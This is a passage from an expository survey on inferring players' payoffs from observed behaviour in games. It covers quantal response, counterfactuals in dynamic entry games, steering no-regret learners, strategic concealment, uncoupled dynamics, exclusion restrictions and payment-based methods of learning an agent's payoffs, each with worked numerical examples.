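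One response is to assume less about the noise. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) directly restricts how choice frequencies respond to payoffs, which makes the theory testable again. If the observer assumes only that better actions are more frequent, they can infer from a defection rate of 82% that defecting has a higher payoff on average, but not how much higher. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, goes further by predicting a set of possible behaviours without choosing a specific formula. Another response is to test the assumption on more games. Haile and colleagues point out that the theory makes falsifiable predictions if the noise can differ between related games only in limited ways.

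Barbara and colleagues avoid the choice by estimating the whole feasible set, which users can narrow later if they learn, for instance, that the game is symmetric. The set consists of the solutions to linear equations and inequalities, so an observer can compute the smallest and largest possible values of any payoff difference and see whether the evidence determines its sign.

A set-valued estimate avoids choosing one candidate arbitrarily, but it still depends on an assumption about behaviour. The player who defects 82% of the time because of noise uses both actions, so an observer who assumes exact Nash play must conclude that cooperating and defecting have the same average payoff. The true difference is 1.5, so the feasible set excludes the true payoffs however much data the observer collects. The player's mistakes lower their average payoff by 0.18 × 1.5, or about 0.27 per round, so a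 tolerance α of at least 0.27 would keep the true payoffs in the set. The observer cannot work out this tolerance from the choice frequencies alone, because it depends on the payoffs they are trying to infer.

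## Acting against an opponent whose payoffs are unknown

An observer who has narrowed a player's payoffs to a set may not need to narrow them further. For example, the noisy prisoner's dilemma player defects 82% of the time against an opponent who cooperates half the time, and the observer needs only that rate to forecast next week's play under the same conditions. The payoffs matter when the opponent or the rules change, or when the observer wants to know who is better off.

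| Purpose | What the observer must know about the player's payoffs |
|---|---|
| Predict play while nothing changes | Nothing beyond the past frequencies |
| Choose a strategy to commit to | Which action is best against each possible strategy |
| Predict play after a fine or subsidy | The differences between actions, in units of the fine, against every strategy the others may switch to |
| Judge the player's welfare | Also the terms that never affect the player's choices |

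Assessing welfare requires the most information about an opponent's payoffs. One-shot play cannot distinguish the original prisoner's dilemma player from the altered one, who would lose from enforced cooperation. Liu and Lin note that knowing a player's payoffs up to a single added constant is enough to predict its best responses but not to identify its absolute welfare.

### Forecasting play after a rule change

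The 82% fits a gain from defecting of 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, but it also fits gains of 3 and 0. Suppose a regulator fines each defection 0.5. If the opponent's behaviour stays the same, the average gain falls from 1.5 to 1 and defection falls to 73% in both cases. But the opponent faces the fine too. If it now cooperates 80% of the time, the average gain after the fine is 1.3 in the first case and 1.9 in the second, so defection falls to 79% in the first and rises to 87% in the second.

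Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, found a similar reversal in a game that unfolds over time. Two firms decide in each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 0.2, a firm that is active alone earns 1.2, two active firms lose 1.2 each, and a firm that leaves collects 0.1. Each firm's payoffs also include private random shocks. A second model produces the same equilibrium behaviour with very different payoffs. In that model, a firm earns nothing unless both are active, in which case it gets between −1.11 and 1.51, depending on who was active before.

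The economists then raised the entry cost by 0.25 in both models. The table gives the probability that a firm is active.

| Active in the last period | Before the change | After, rival's strategy fixed (both models) | New equilibrium, first model | New equilibrium, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 57.6% | 52.7% | 63.4% | 51.6% |
| Only the rival | 30.5% | 25.7% | 20.7% | 24.3% |
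| Only this firm | 84.2% | 87.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% |
| Both firms | 59.5% | 64.3% | 69.2% | 61.2% |

In the first model, having the market to itself is valuable to a firm, and a higher entry cost protects that position, so more firms enter an empty market. In the second model, a lone firm earns nothing, and the higher cost discourages entry.

The models agree in the third column because a firm facing a fixed rival is in effect a single decision-maker. For a single decision-maker, payoff functions that fit the same choices differ only by the kind of state bonus that Liu and Lin describe, which cancels out over time. Adding a known cost to two such functions doesn't change the difference between them, so the difference still cancels. But the cancellation depends on the probabilities of moving from one state to another. When the rival changes its strategy, those probabilities change and the bonuses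 no longer cancel.

The new equilibrium of one model is not an equilibrium of the other, so the disagreement does not come from having several equilibria to choose from. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that forecasts of this kind are generally not identified in dynamic games, but they give one example and no general proof. An economist who knew that lone firms make money could also reject the second model. Other restrictions are harder to check. Researchers often set the payoff from staying out to zero in every state and call this a normalisation, although it assumes the payoff does not depend on the state.

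Some forecasts are the same under every payoff function that fits the observed choices. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (2021) gives general conditions for this in single-agent models. When forecasts differ, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on quantities such as average welfare. These bounds tighten as the economist adds mild assumptions.

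### Steering a learner with unknown payoffs

Someone who plays against a learner may want to exploit its behaviour as well as predict it. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies an "optimizer" that repeatedly plays a no-regret learner, whose regret per round against its best fixed action in hindsight shrinks to zero. The optimizer aims for its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a strategy and having the learner best-respond. Deng, Schneider and Sivan had earlier shown that, under mild conditions, an optimizer that knows the learner's payoffs can get as close to this value as it likes.

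Zhang and colleagues prove that this fails when the optimizer does not know the learner's payoffs, even if there are only two possibilities. In their two games (with a small constant set to 0.1), the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left or Right:

| | Optimizer, Left | Optimizer, Right | Learner in game 1, Left | Learner in game 1, Right | Learner in game 2, Left | Learner in game 2, Right |
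|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In game 1, the learner always prefers Right, so the optimizer's best strategy is Bottom, which earns 0.1. In game 2, the learner prefers Left whenever the optimizer plays Top more than half the time, so the optimizer can earn almost 0.5 by playing Top slightly more than half the time.

Suppose the learner plays Right in every round of either game. An optimizer that does well in game 1 must play Bottom in almost every round. In game 2 it sees the same actions and receives the same payoffs, so it plays Bottom there too and earns about 0.1 per round instead of 0.5. The learner has no regret, because Right is the best response to Bottom.

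The optimizer could experiment with Top, but the learner can ignore the experiment and still have zero regret over the whole game. Suppose the optimizer plays Top in 10,000 of a million rounds. In game 2, a learner who always plays Right earns 990,000, while one who always played Left would have earned 10,000.

A learner that always played Right would not be a no-regret learner in game 2, because it would earn nothing against an optimizer that always played Top. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the learner track how far the optimizer's earnings have fallen below 0.1 per round. If the shortfall passes a threshold, the learner switches to a standard no-regret algorithm. They set the threshold high enough that an optimizer that does well in game 1 will almost never reach it, but low enough that the learner's regret per round still goes to zero.

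This threshold depends on the optimizer's algorithm, so the order of the quantifiers matters. For every optimizer algorithm there is a no-regret learner that makes it lose a constant amount per round, relative to its Stackelberg value, in one of the two games. No optimizer algorithm therefore works against all no-regret learners. It doesn't follow that one learner can defeat every optimizer, or that any particular learner is hard to exploit. (As printed, the theorem always places the loss in game 2. The proof covers only optimizers that succeed in game 1 when the learner always plays Right, and the others lose in game 1.)

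The optimizer cannot identify the combination of payoffs and learning rule, because a stubborn learner in game 2 produces the same data as an ordinary one in game 1. Restricting the learning rule can remove this ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues cite Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, who showed that an optimizer can learn to steer a learner whose regret must be low over every stretch of rounds. Such a learner could not ignore 10,000 consecutive rounds of Top.

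### Best-response regions

The optimizer does not need to know the learner's exact payoffs. The best-response region of a learner's action, which Zhang and colleagues call a facet, is the set of optimizer strategies against which that action is best. In game 1, the region for Right contains every strategy and the region for Left is empty. In game 2, Left's region contains the strategies that play Top at least half the time, and Right's contains those that play Top at most half the time.

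These regions are enough to compute the Stackelberg value. For each of the learner's actions, the optimizer finds its highest-earning strategy in that action's region, assuming the learner takes that action. This is a linear programme because the regions have flat boundaries. The optimizer then picks the best of these solutions. In game 2, the best strategy in Left's region earns 0.5 and the best in Right's earns 0.1. Rescaled or strategically equivalent payoffs have the same regions, so the optimizer doesn't need to tell them apart.

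The best strategy usually lies on a boundary, where the learner is indifferent and may choose the action that the optimizer does not want. The optimizer therefore has to stay slightly inside the region. Suppose game 2 lasts a million rounds and the learner's regret is at most 1,000. If the optimizer plays Top 51.5% of the time, the learner loses 0.03 each time it plays Right, so it can do so in at most about 33,000 rounds. The optimizer loses up to 14,600 in those rounds and another 15,000 by staying inside the region, for a total of about 0.03 per round. In general, if the learner's regret over T rounds is f(T), the optimizer's loss is of order √(T f(T)). Zhang and colleagues show that this rate is essentially the best possible. They exclude games in which some action is a best response only where another action does equally well.

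They also show how to find the regions for two types of learner:

- An ascent learner always shifts towards actions that would have earned more against the optimizer's last strategy. If each player has two actions, the direction of the shift reveals which side of the boundary that strategy is on. The optimizer can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and ten trials locate it to within about 0.001. The method extends to more optimizer actions, but whether it extends to more learner actions is an open question.
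- A mirror-ascent learner updates its probabilities by a formula that depends on its payoffs, and the optimizer knows the formula and the step sizes. In a common version, the learner multiplies each action's probability by exp(0.1 × payoff) and rescales. If the odds of Left against Right rise by a factor of e^0.1 after the optimizer plays Top, then Left pays 1 more than Right against Top. Rescaling hides any amount added to both payoffs, but this doesn't affect the regions. If the updates are noisy, the optimizer repeats each action and averages.

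### Strategic concealment

Ascent and mirror-ascent learners reveal their payoffs because they follow their rules whatever the optimizer does with the information. A player who plans ahead may instead practise strategic concealment, choosing its behaviour so that others cannot infer the game. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies when concealment benefits the player. In its model, two players repeatedly play a game drawn from a known distribution. One player knows which game it is, while the other has at most an imperfect signal. Each player chooses an algorithm for the whole interaction, and in equilibrium neither could raise its long-run average payoff by choosing a different one.

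The following two games show the incentive with simpler payoffs than theirs. The games are equally likely, and the uninformed player has the same payoffs in both.

| | Uninformed player, C | Uninformed player, D | Informed player in game 1, C | Informed player in game 1, D | Informed player in game 2, C | Informed player in game 2, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
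| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The informed player always prefers A in game 1 and B in game 2. If the other player knew the game, it would commit to C in game 1 and D in game 2, for an average Stackelberg value of 1.5. To average 1.5 without knowing the game, it would have to end up at (A, C) in game 1 and (B, D) in game 2. But in game 2 the informed player earns only 0.1 at (B, D), and it could earn 0.9 by behaving as it would in game 1, which would lead to (A, C), so the two algorithms are not in equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the informed player plays A in both games and the uninformed player plays C, switching to D if it ever sees B. The uninformed player then averages 1 and never learns which game it is in.

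Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove two general results. First, for any distribution of games, there is an equilibrium in which the informed player gets its Stackelberg value in every game. The informed player plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, and the other player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. A player using such an algorithm could not have gained much by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Earlier work had shown that no opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value against such an algorithm in the long run.

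Second, for any imperfect signal quality, there are two games in which a player with a signal of at most that quality falls short of its average Stackelberg value by a constant amount in every equilibrium. The games depend on the signal quality, and their payoffs become more extreme as it approaches perfection, so the result does not imply that a nearly informed player does badly in typical games.

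The less-informed player may learn which game it is in and still not get its Stackelberg value. In some equilibria, its own best responses eventually reveal the game, but the informed player would have behaved differently from the start against an algorithm that used this knowledge to get that value. The less-informed player can reach its Stackelberg value if it learns from outside signals that improve over time, because its opponent cannot influence those signals.

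If neither player is fully informed, the player with the better signal does not necessarily do better. In one example, the player with the worse signal can learn which of two games is being played from its own payoff in a single round, while the other player's payoffs are the same in both games.

### Committing to a policy in advance

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion under different assumptions. A leader publicly commits to a policy that specifies its strategy after every possible history. The follower knows its own payoffs (its "type"), which never change, and maximises its total payoff over all rounds. The leader knows how likely each type is.

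Even with this power to commit, learning can be useless. Suppose a seller repeatedly offers an item to one buyer who values it at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. A constant price of 96 earns an average of 32 per round. The seller could instead charge 96 and, if the buyer refuses, 35 in the next round. But a buyer with a value of 96 would refuse the first offer to gain 61 from the second. The seller would expect to earn about 23 over the two rounds, compared with 64 from the constant price. The No Learning Theorem, a known result about pricing, states that no policy that responds to the buyer's past choices can beat the best constant price against a patient buyer with a fixed value.

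The theorem can fail after a small change to the game. Suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, but can randomise between them before the buyer decides. The best constant policy mixes 22 and 61 for an average price of 35, and earns 23.3 per round. The seller could instead charge 61 in the first round, then keep that price if the buyer accepts or offer the mixture if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 35 by accepting in the first round. Refusing would conceal its value but raise its second-round gain by only 26, so it accepts. The seller then earns about 26.2 per round, more than with the constant policy.

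Albert and colleagues generalise this idea. Suppose that when the leader plays its best constant strategy, some group of types has best responses that no other type shares, and that the leader would prefer a different strategy against this group alone. The leader can then play the constant strategy until the last round and change it only if the follower has always responded like a member of the group. Imitating the group would lower other types' payoffs in every round and could benefit them only in the last, so none of them will do it if the game is long enough. This proves that learning can raise the leader's payoff, but the guaranteed gain comes from a single round, so the gain per round goes to zero as the game gets longer.

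The condition often holds in random games. If the followers' payoffs are drawn independently from a suitably symmetric distribution and the leader has no dominant action, the probability that the condition fails shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of types. In simulations with five leader actions and five follower actions, it held in 40 of 100 games with two types and in 71 of 100 with five types. With 15 follower actions and five types, it held in 98 of 100.

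Some games allow a large gain in every round. In another of their examples, the leader earns 1 for matching the follower's action and 0 otherwise. One type of follower always prefers the first action and the other always prefers the second, but both earn more when the leader fails to match them. A constant strategy earns 0.5 per round. The policy printed in the paper starts with the first action and switches permanently once the follower plays the second. This fails in games of three or more rounds, because a follower who prefers the first action can play the second once and then benefit from the mismatch for the rest of the game. The leader can instead copy the follower's previous action. The follower then loses at least as much from each deception as it gains, and the leader earns almost 1 per round if indifferent followers are honest.

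These results are consistent with those of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, as the concealment example shows. If the uninformed player can commit, its best constant strategy is D, which earns an average of 1. It can do better by playing C 10% of the time as long as the informed player has only played A. In game 2, the informed player would earn 0.09 per round by posing as the game 1 player and 0.1 by playing B, so it reveals itself. The uninformed player then averages 1.05, which is more than the constant strategy earns but far below 1.5. If the uninformed player played C more than a ninth of the time, the informed player would go back to posing as the game 1 player.

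Without commitment, even this gain is at risk, because followers hide information that they expect the leader to use against them later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. For example, a worker may produce less today to avoid a higher quota next year.

### Learning rules that ignore other players' payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) identifies a limitation in the learning rule rather than in the data. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Most familiar rules, such as best-response dynamics, are uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell consider uncoupled rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and have no memory. They prove that for some games with a single Nash equilibrium, no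 such rule converges to equilibrium in all the games close to them.

One example has three players in a circle, each with two actions. Each player earns something only by choosing a different action from the next player. In the original game, both kinds of mismatch pay 1, and in equilibrium everyone plays each action half the time. Now suppose player 3's payoff for one kind of mismatch rises to 1.1. Player 3's payoff depends on whether its action differs from player 1's, so in the new equilibrium player 1 must play one action with probability about 0.524 to keep player 3 indifferent. Players 2 and 3 still play each action half the time.

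Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must move player 1 in the same way in both. A rule that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at rest at 0.524 when the others play one half, so it must also do so in the original game, where 0.524 is not the equilibrium probability. This holds for every nearby probability, so player 1 never corrects its own deviation while the others stay at one half. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. The matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts, as they would need to for small deviations to die out at an exponential rate. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) points out that a parameter the player's rule cannot use controls the player's equilibrium strategy.

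The theorem does not apply to some special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which the players' actions may be statistically linked.

Players can achieve much more if they randomise and remember the last two rounds. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell assume that players see everyone's actions but know only their own payoffs. A player repeats an action if everyone played the same way in the last two rounds and the player's own action was a best response. Otherwise the player picks an action at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, play eventually reaches one and stays there with probability 1. Remembering only the latest round is not enough in general to guarantee this.

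This rule can be very slow because it amounts to a random search. With three players, ten actions each and one equilibrium, the players have to play the equilibrium combination by chance in two consecutive rounds, which takes about a million rounds. If the only equilibria are mixed, rules with a longer memory can bring the long-run frequencies of play close to an equilibrium. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that uncoupled rules with extra internal variables can converge to mixed equilibria.

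Uncoupledness and non-identifiability are different restrictions. No rule can distinguish observationally equivalent payoffs, however much memory it has. An uncoupled rule, in contrast, may ignore payoffs that the players could work out or even already know. In the circle game, a rule that moved every player straight towards the equilibrium would converge, but it would have to use all three payoff functions. Players who follow the two-round rule can reach an equilibrium without identifying one another's payoffs, as can the players in Jordan's model.

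## Interventions that separate the candidate payoffs

Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, the noisy prisoner's dilemma player would behave the same way whether defecting gains it 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, or 3 and 0, because the average gain is 1.5 in both cases. Against an opponent who cooperates 80% of the time, the average gain is 1.8 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so the player would defect 86% and 92% of the time, respectively. About 240 rounds against this second opponent would typically shift the odds between the two candidates by a factor of 100.

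Candidates that predict the same data under one set of conditions often predict different data under another, so an observer can tell them apart by finding or creating such conditions. Each new condition adds an equation. If g_C and g_D are the gains against a cooperator and a defector, play against the first opponent gives 0.5g_C + 0.5g_D = 1.5. If the player then defects 86% of the time against the second opponent, 0.8g_C + 0.2g_D = 1.8, and the only solution to both equations is g_C = 2 and g_D = 1. This works because the player's payoffs stay the same when the opponent changes. Otherwise, the second equation would introduce new unknowns.

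### Factors that shift only one player's payoffs

An economist usually cannot assign a firm a new rival, but may find a factor that changes how the rival behaves. An exclusion restriction is the assumption that an observed factor affects one player's payoffs but not another's. Rainfall was such a factor in Koopmans's market.

Jeong (2025), in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, sets out the standard entry game for two firms. A firm that stays out earns nothing, and firm i earns the following if it enters:

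πᵢ + δᵢ × (1 if the rival enters, 0 if not) + εᵢ.

Here πᵢ is the firm's profit as a monopolist, δᵢ is the (negative) effect of competition, and εᵢ is a random shock. Population affects both firms' profits, but each firm's costs affect only its own.

Suppose each firm knows its own shock but not its rival's, and the shocks produce quantal responses with η = 1. Firm 1's log odds of entering are then π₁ + δ₁p₂, where p₂ is the probability that the rival enters. The economist assumes that distance from the rival's headquarters raises the rival's costs and has no direct effect on firm 1.

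| Markets | Rival enters | Firm 1 enters | Firm 1's log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the rival's headquarters | 80% | 35% | −0.6 |
| Far from the rival's headquarters | 30% | 60% | 0.4 |

The nearby markets alone give π₁ + 0.8δ₁ = −0.6. This fits a firm with π₁ = 1 and δ₁ = −2, but also one with π₁ = −0.6 and δ₁ = 0, whose payoff does not depend on competition. The distant markets give a second equation, π₁ + 0.3δ₁ = 0.4. Subtracting the two equations gives δ₁ = −2, so π₁ = 1. A firm unaffected by competition would have entered 35% of the time in both kinds of market.

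These data do not identify the rival's payoffs. The rival also faces different entry rates in the two kinds of market (35% and 60%), but its own costs differ between them, so the economist has two equations and three unknowns. Identifying the rival's payoffs requires a second factor, one that affects only firm 1.

*Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) describes the general idea as varying the other players' choice probabilities while keeping the player's own payoff fixed. The calculation is harder when the firms know each other's shocks, because a market may then have several equilibria. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, show that firm-specific factors can still locally identify both the payoffs and the rule that determines which equilibrium the firms play. For large retailers,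 they suggest using distance from headquarters or distribution centres as such a factor. Among contractors deciding whether to bid on California highway projects, they found that an equilibrium was more likely to occur if it maximised the contractors' joint profits.

Jeong drops the assumption that firms know their own shocks and instead models them as paying for information about their profits. Exclusion restrictions help identify both the payoffs and the cost of information. Applied to US airlines, the model implies that low-cost carriers acquire less precise information about their profits than other airlines do.

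The economist needs a good reason to believe an exclusion restriction, because the estimate can be badly wrong if the restriction is false. Suppose that markets far from the rival's headquarters are also poorer, which lowers firm 1's profit there by 0.5. If the rival still enters 30% of them, firm 1's log odds are −0.1 instead of 0.4, and the economist will estimate δ₁ as −1, half its true size. Data from more markets at the same two distances would not correct the error. Markets at a third distance would provide a partial check, because the restriction implies that firm 1's log odds are a linear function of the rival's entry rate.

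### Choosing informative strategies

An agent playing the game can create the variation itself. In the model of Bergerault and colleagues, a leader announces a strategy each round and sees one action by the follower. The leader needs to estimate the follower's payoffs only well enough that the best strategy against the estimated follower is nearly the best against the real one. Bergerault and colleagues call this strategic identifiability, a weaker goal than recovering the exact payoffs. They measure the error by the leader's Stackelberg sub-optimality, which is how far the payoff from its chosen strategy falls short of its Stackelberg value.

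The leader may be unable to achieve even this goal if it never varies its strategy. Suppose both players choose action 1 or 2, and the leader earns 1 whenever the follower chooses action 1. One possible follower earns 0.75 for matching the leader's action and 0.25 otherwise, and the other has these payoffs reversed. If the leader chooses its action by tossing a fair coin every round, either follower gets 0.5 on average from both actions and chooses each half the time. The leader therefore can't learn which follower it faces, however many rounds it plays this way.

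The leader's best strategy depends on which follower it faces. With η = 2, the matching follower chooses 1 about 73% of the time if the leader always plays 1, and the mismatching follower does so if the leader always plays 2. If the leader picks the wrong strategy, the follower chooses 1 only 27% of the time, and the leader earns 0.46 less per round than it would with the right one. A leader that keeps tossing the coin earns 0.23 less per round, whichever follower it faces.

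Bergerault and colleagues prove that every fixed leader strategy has such a pair of followers. Given only responses to that strategy, an algorithm cannot guarantee, with probability above one half, a sub-optimality below a constant that depends only on η (about 0.13 when η = 2). The pair depends on the strategy, so responses to another strategy may easily distinguish the two followers. In the example, about ten rounds of always playing 1 would shift the odds between them by a factor of 100.

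Their algorithm looks for such strategies automatically. It assumes that the follower's payoff is a weighted sum of d known features and that the follower plays a quantal response with a known η. The weights are unknown. For each leader strategy μ, the algorithm can estimate I_μ, the Fisher information matrix for one response to μ. It then proceeds as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, play a precomputed mix of actions that provides information about every combination of weights that can affect the follower's choices.
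2. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood from all the responses so far.
3. Play the strategy μ that maximises trace(G⁻¹I_μ), where G is the total information collected so far.
4. Record the follower's response and return to step 2.

The trace favours strategies that add information where the existing data provide little. If the leader has 100 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another, a strategy that adds 1 unit about the first scores 0.01, while a strategy that adds half a unit about the second scores 0.5.

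After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, the sub-optimality is at most of order Rd/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where R is the leader's largest possible payoff in absolute terms. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on K. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game with d leader actions, only one of which makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants. For d ≥ 32 and K ≥ 4d, every algorithm has an expected sub-optimality of at least (R/44)√(d/K) for some choice of that action. This leaves a gap of √d between the two bounds. (The paper also states an upper bound on the expected error that would close the gap, but the theorem it relies on does not support the smaller power of d.)

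The upper bound also requires a warm-up phase whose length grows like e^(2ηS), where S bounds the size of the weights. If ηS = 5, this factor is about 22,000. A follower who responds strongly to payoffs almost never takes its worse actions, so its choices provide little information about how much worse those actions are. The warm-up may matter much less in practice, since 50 warm-up rounds made little difference in the anti-poaching experiment described next.

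Bergerault and colleagues based this experiment on recorded elephant movements in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules and poachers among 23 locations. The poachers' payoff depends on three features: the value of a location, how much of it the patrol covers, and the product of the two. Over 50 runs, the new algorithm roughly matched or beat five alternatives. Two used random patrol strategies, and three learned from patrols that already played an optimal or equilibrium strategy. The best of those three did almost as well as the new algorithm for the rangers' original objective. The new algorithm had a clearer advantage when the rangers had to pursue ten other objectives without collecting more data. Knowing the responses to only one patrol strategy is least useful in that case.

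A second experiment used a game in which only one of the leader's actions affects the follower's payoffs. When the leader has 100 actions, one response to an even mixture of them provides about 1/4,200 as much information as one response to the informative action. The algorithm learned quickly in this game, while the two methods based on random strategies fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew.

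### Finding a payoff difference with payments

Someone outside the game can intervene by paying the players. Suppose an agent prefers action A to action B by 0.37, but an observer knows only that the difference is between 0 and 1. The observer offers a payment for choosing B. An agent that best-responds will take the offer if the payment is above 0.37 and refuse it if the payment is below. By always offering the midpoint of the remaining interval, the observer halves the interval with each choice:

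| Payment for B | Agent's choice | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | A | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | B | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | A | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 0.34375 | A | 0.34375 to 0.375 |
| 0.359375 | A | 0.359375 to 0.375 |
| 0.3671875 | A | 0.3671875 to 0.375 |

A payment that leaves the choice unchanged is as useful as one that changes it, because it raises the lower end of the interval. After seven offers, the midpoint of the interval is 0.371, which is within 0.004 of the true value. Ten offers would narrow the interval to a width of less than 0.001. The estimate is in units of money, so it also supplies the payoff scale, which noisy choices do not determine.

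### Payments to agents that are still learning

A no-regret learner may respond to a payment only after many rounds. Suppose its regret over N rounds is at most √N. When the observer pays it 0.375 for choosing B, B is better than A by only 0.005 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret can be as high as 100, but always choosing A would give it a regret of only 50. The observer could therefore see 10,000 choices of A and wrongly conclude that, without the payment, A is better than B by more than 0.375.

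If the learner has only two actions and one is better by g, it can choose the other in at most C√N/g of the N rounds. To keep this to at most a quarter of the rounds, the observer needs N ≥ 16C²/g², which is about 950 rounds when the payment is 0.5 but 640,000 when it is 0.375. The observer does not know g, so it cannot tell in advance how long to run each test.

Yorulmaz and Başar solve this problem in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* by testing two payments at each step. If the current interval has width w, they place the payments w/4 below and w/4 above its midpoint. The true difference is at least w/4 away from one of them, so if each test lasts 256C²/w² rounds, at least one gives a clear result, meaning that the agent chooses the target action in at least three quarters or at most one quarter of the rounds.

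In the example, the first two payments are 0.25 and 0.75, and each test lasts 256 rounds. At 0.75, B is better by 0.38, so the learner can choose A at most 42 times, and the result is clear. At 0.25, A is better by only 0.12, so the learner could choose B up to 133 times, and the test may be inconclusive. After allowing for the learner's mistakes, the test at 0.75 shows that the difference is at most 0.83. Each step is guaranteed to remove only a sixth of the interval, rather than half. Reaching the precision in the table could take 27 steps and about 22 million rounds, compared with seven rounds for an agent that best-responds.

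Learners can also build up credit from earlier rounds, as the learner that ignored 10,000 rounds of Top did in the steering example. Yorulmaz and Başar avoid this by giving each test a new label, called a context. They assume the agent learns separately in each context and meets the regret bound in each, so it cannot use credit from one test in another.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that needs no labels when there is only one agent. The observer starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent took and raises the others, keeping the average payment at 1. The payments tend towards values that make all the actions equally attractive. In the example, they average about 0.815 for A and 1.185 for B, a difference of 0.37.

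This works because the observer and the agent are in effect playing a zero-sum game, in which the agent tries to maximise its payoff plus payment and the observer tries to minimise it. The two players' regrets in such a game must sum to at least zero, so if the observer also has low regret, the agent's regret cannot be far below zero.

With several agents, an observer testing one of them also has to control what the others do. Suppose it wants to learn player 1's payoffs when player 2 plays Left. If all payoffs are between 0 and 1, paying player 2 a bonus of 2 for Left makes Left better by at least 1, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 can then play Right in at most C√N rounds, or 100 out of 10,000 when C = 1. Both papers repeat this method for every combination of the other players' actions.

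### Assumptions and numbers of rounds

The table compares the three approaches, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For the two payment methods, ε is the largest error in the estimated payoffs. For Bergerault and colleagues' approach, ε is the leader's sub-optimality. M is the number of combinations of all the players' actions, and m is the largest number of actions any agent has.

| | Bergerault and colleagues | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Yorulmaz and Başar |
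|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The leader's own strategy | Payments, and signals if there are several agents | Payments and contexts |
| Observations | One follower action per round | Mixed strategies, though sampled actions are also enough | Sampled actions |
| Assumed behaviour | Quantal response with known η | Regret of at most C√T under each signal, where T is the length of the whole experiment | Regret of at most C√N in each context, where N is the number of rounds in that context |
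| Rounds with one agent | d²R²/ε², after the warm-up | (m³ + C²m²)/ε² | C²m/ε² |
| Rounds with n agents | Not studied | (nm³M³ + n⁴m⁴M²C²)/ε² | n³MC²/ε² |

Yorulmaz and Başar's bound grows linearly with M, while the earlier bound by Zhang, Chen and colleagues grows with M³. Yorulmaz and Başar list the earlier bound with M⁵, but its proof gives M³. Part of the improvement comes from the stronger assumption that agents have low regret even in short tests and start afresh in every context, where the number of contexts grows with M. An agent that recognises the same game under a new label may not start afresh.

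Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that every payment method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds to learn an agent's payoffs to within ε, because an agent whose regret over T rounds is bounded by C√T can act as if its payoffs differed from their true values by up to C/(2√T) without breaking the bound. If C = 1, no observer can measure payoffs with an error below 0.005 in 10,000 rounds.

When players move one after another, the observer may see only the moves actually made. Yorulmaz and Başar pay players to follow paths that lead to the decision they want to test. In the stopping game, for example, an observer could pay player 1 to continue and then learn how much more player 2 earns from sharing than from spoiling. But payments cannot make a random event happen more often. If the smallest chance of reaching a decision is ρ, their upper bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/ρ², which is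 10,000 when ρ is 1%. Their lower bound grows only with 1/ρ, so a faster method may be possible.

### Limits and possible remedies

Payments for a player's own actions cannot reveal W, the part of the payoff that depends only on what the others do. The original prisoner's dilemma player and the altered one would each cooperate if paid slightly more than 2 against a cooperator or slightly more than 1 against a defector. The goal in both papers on payments is therefore to learn payoffs only up to W.

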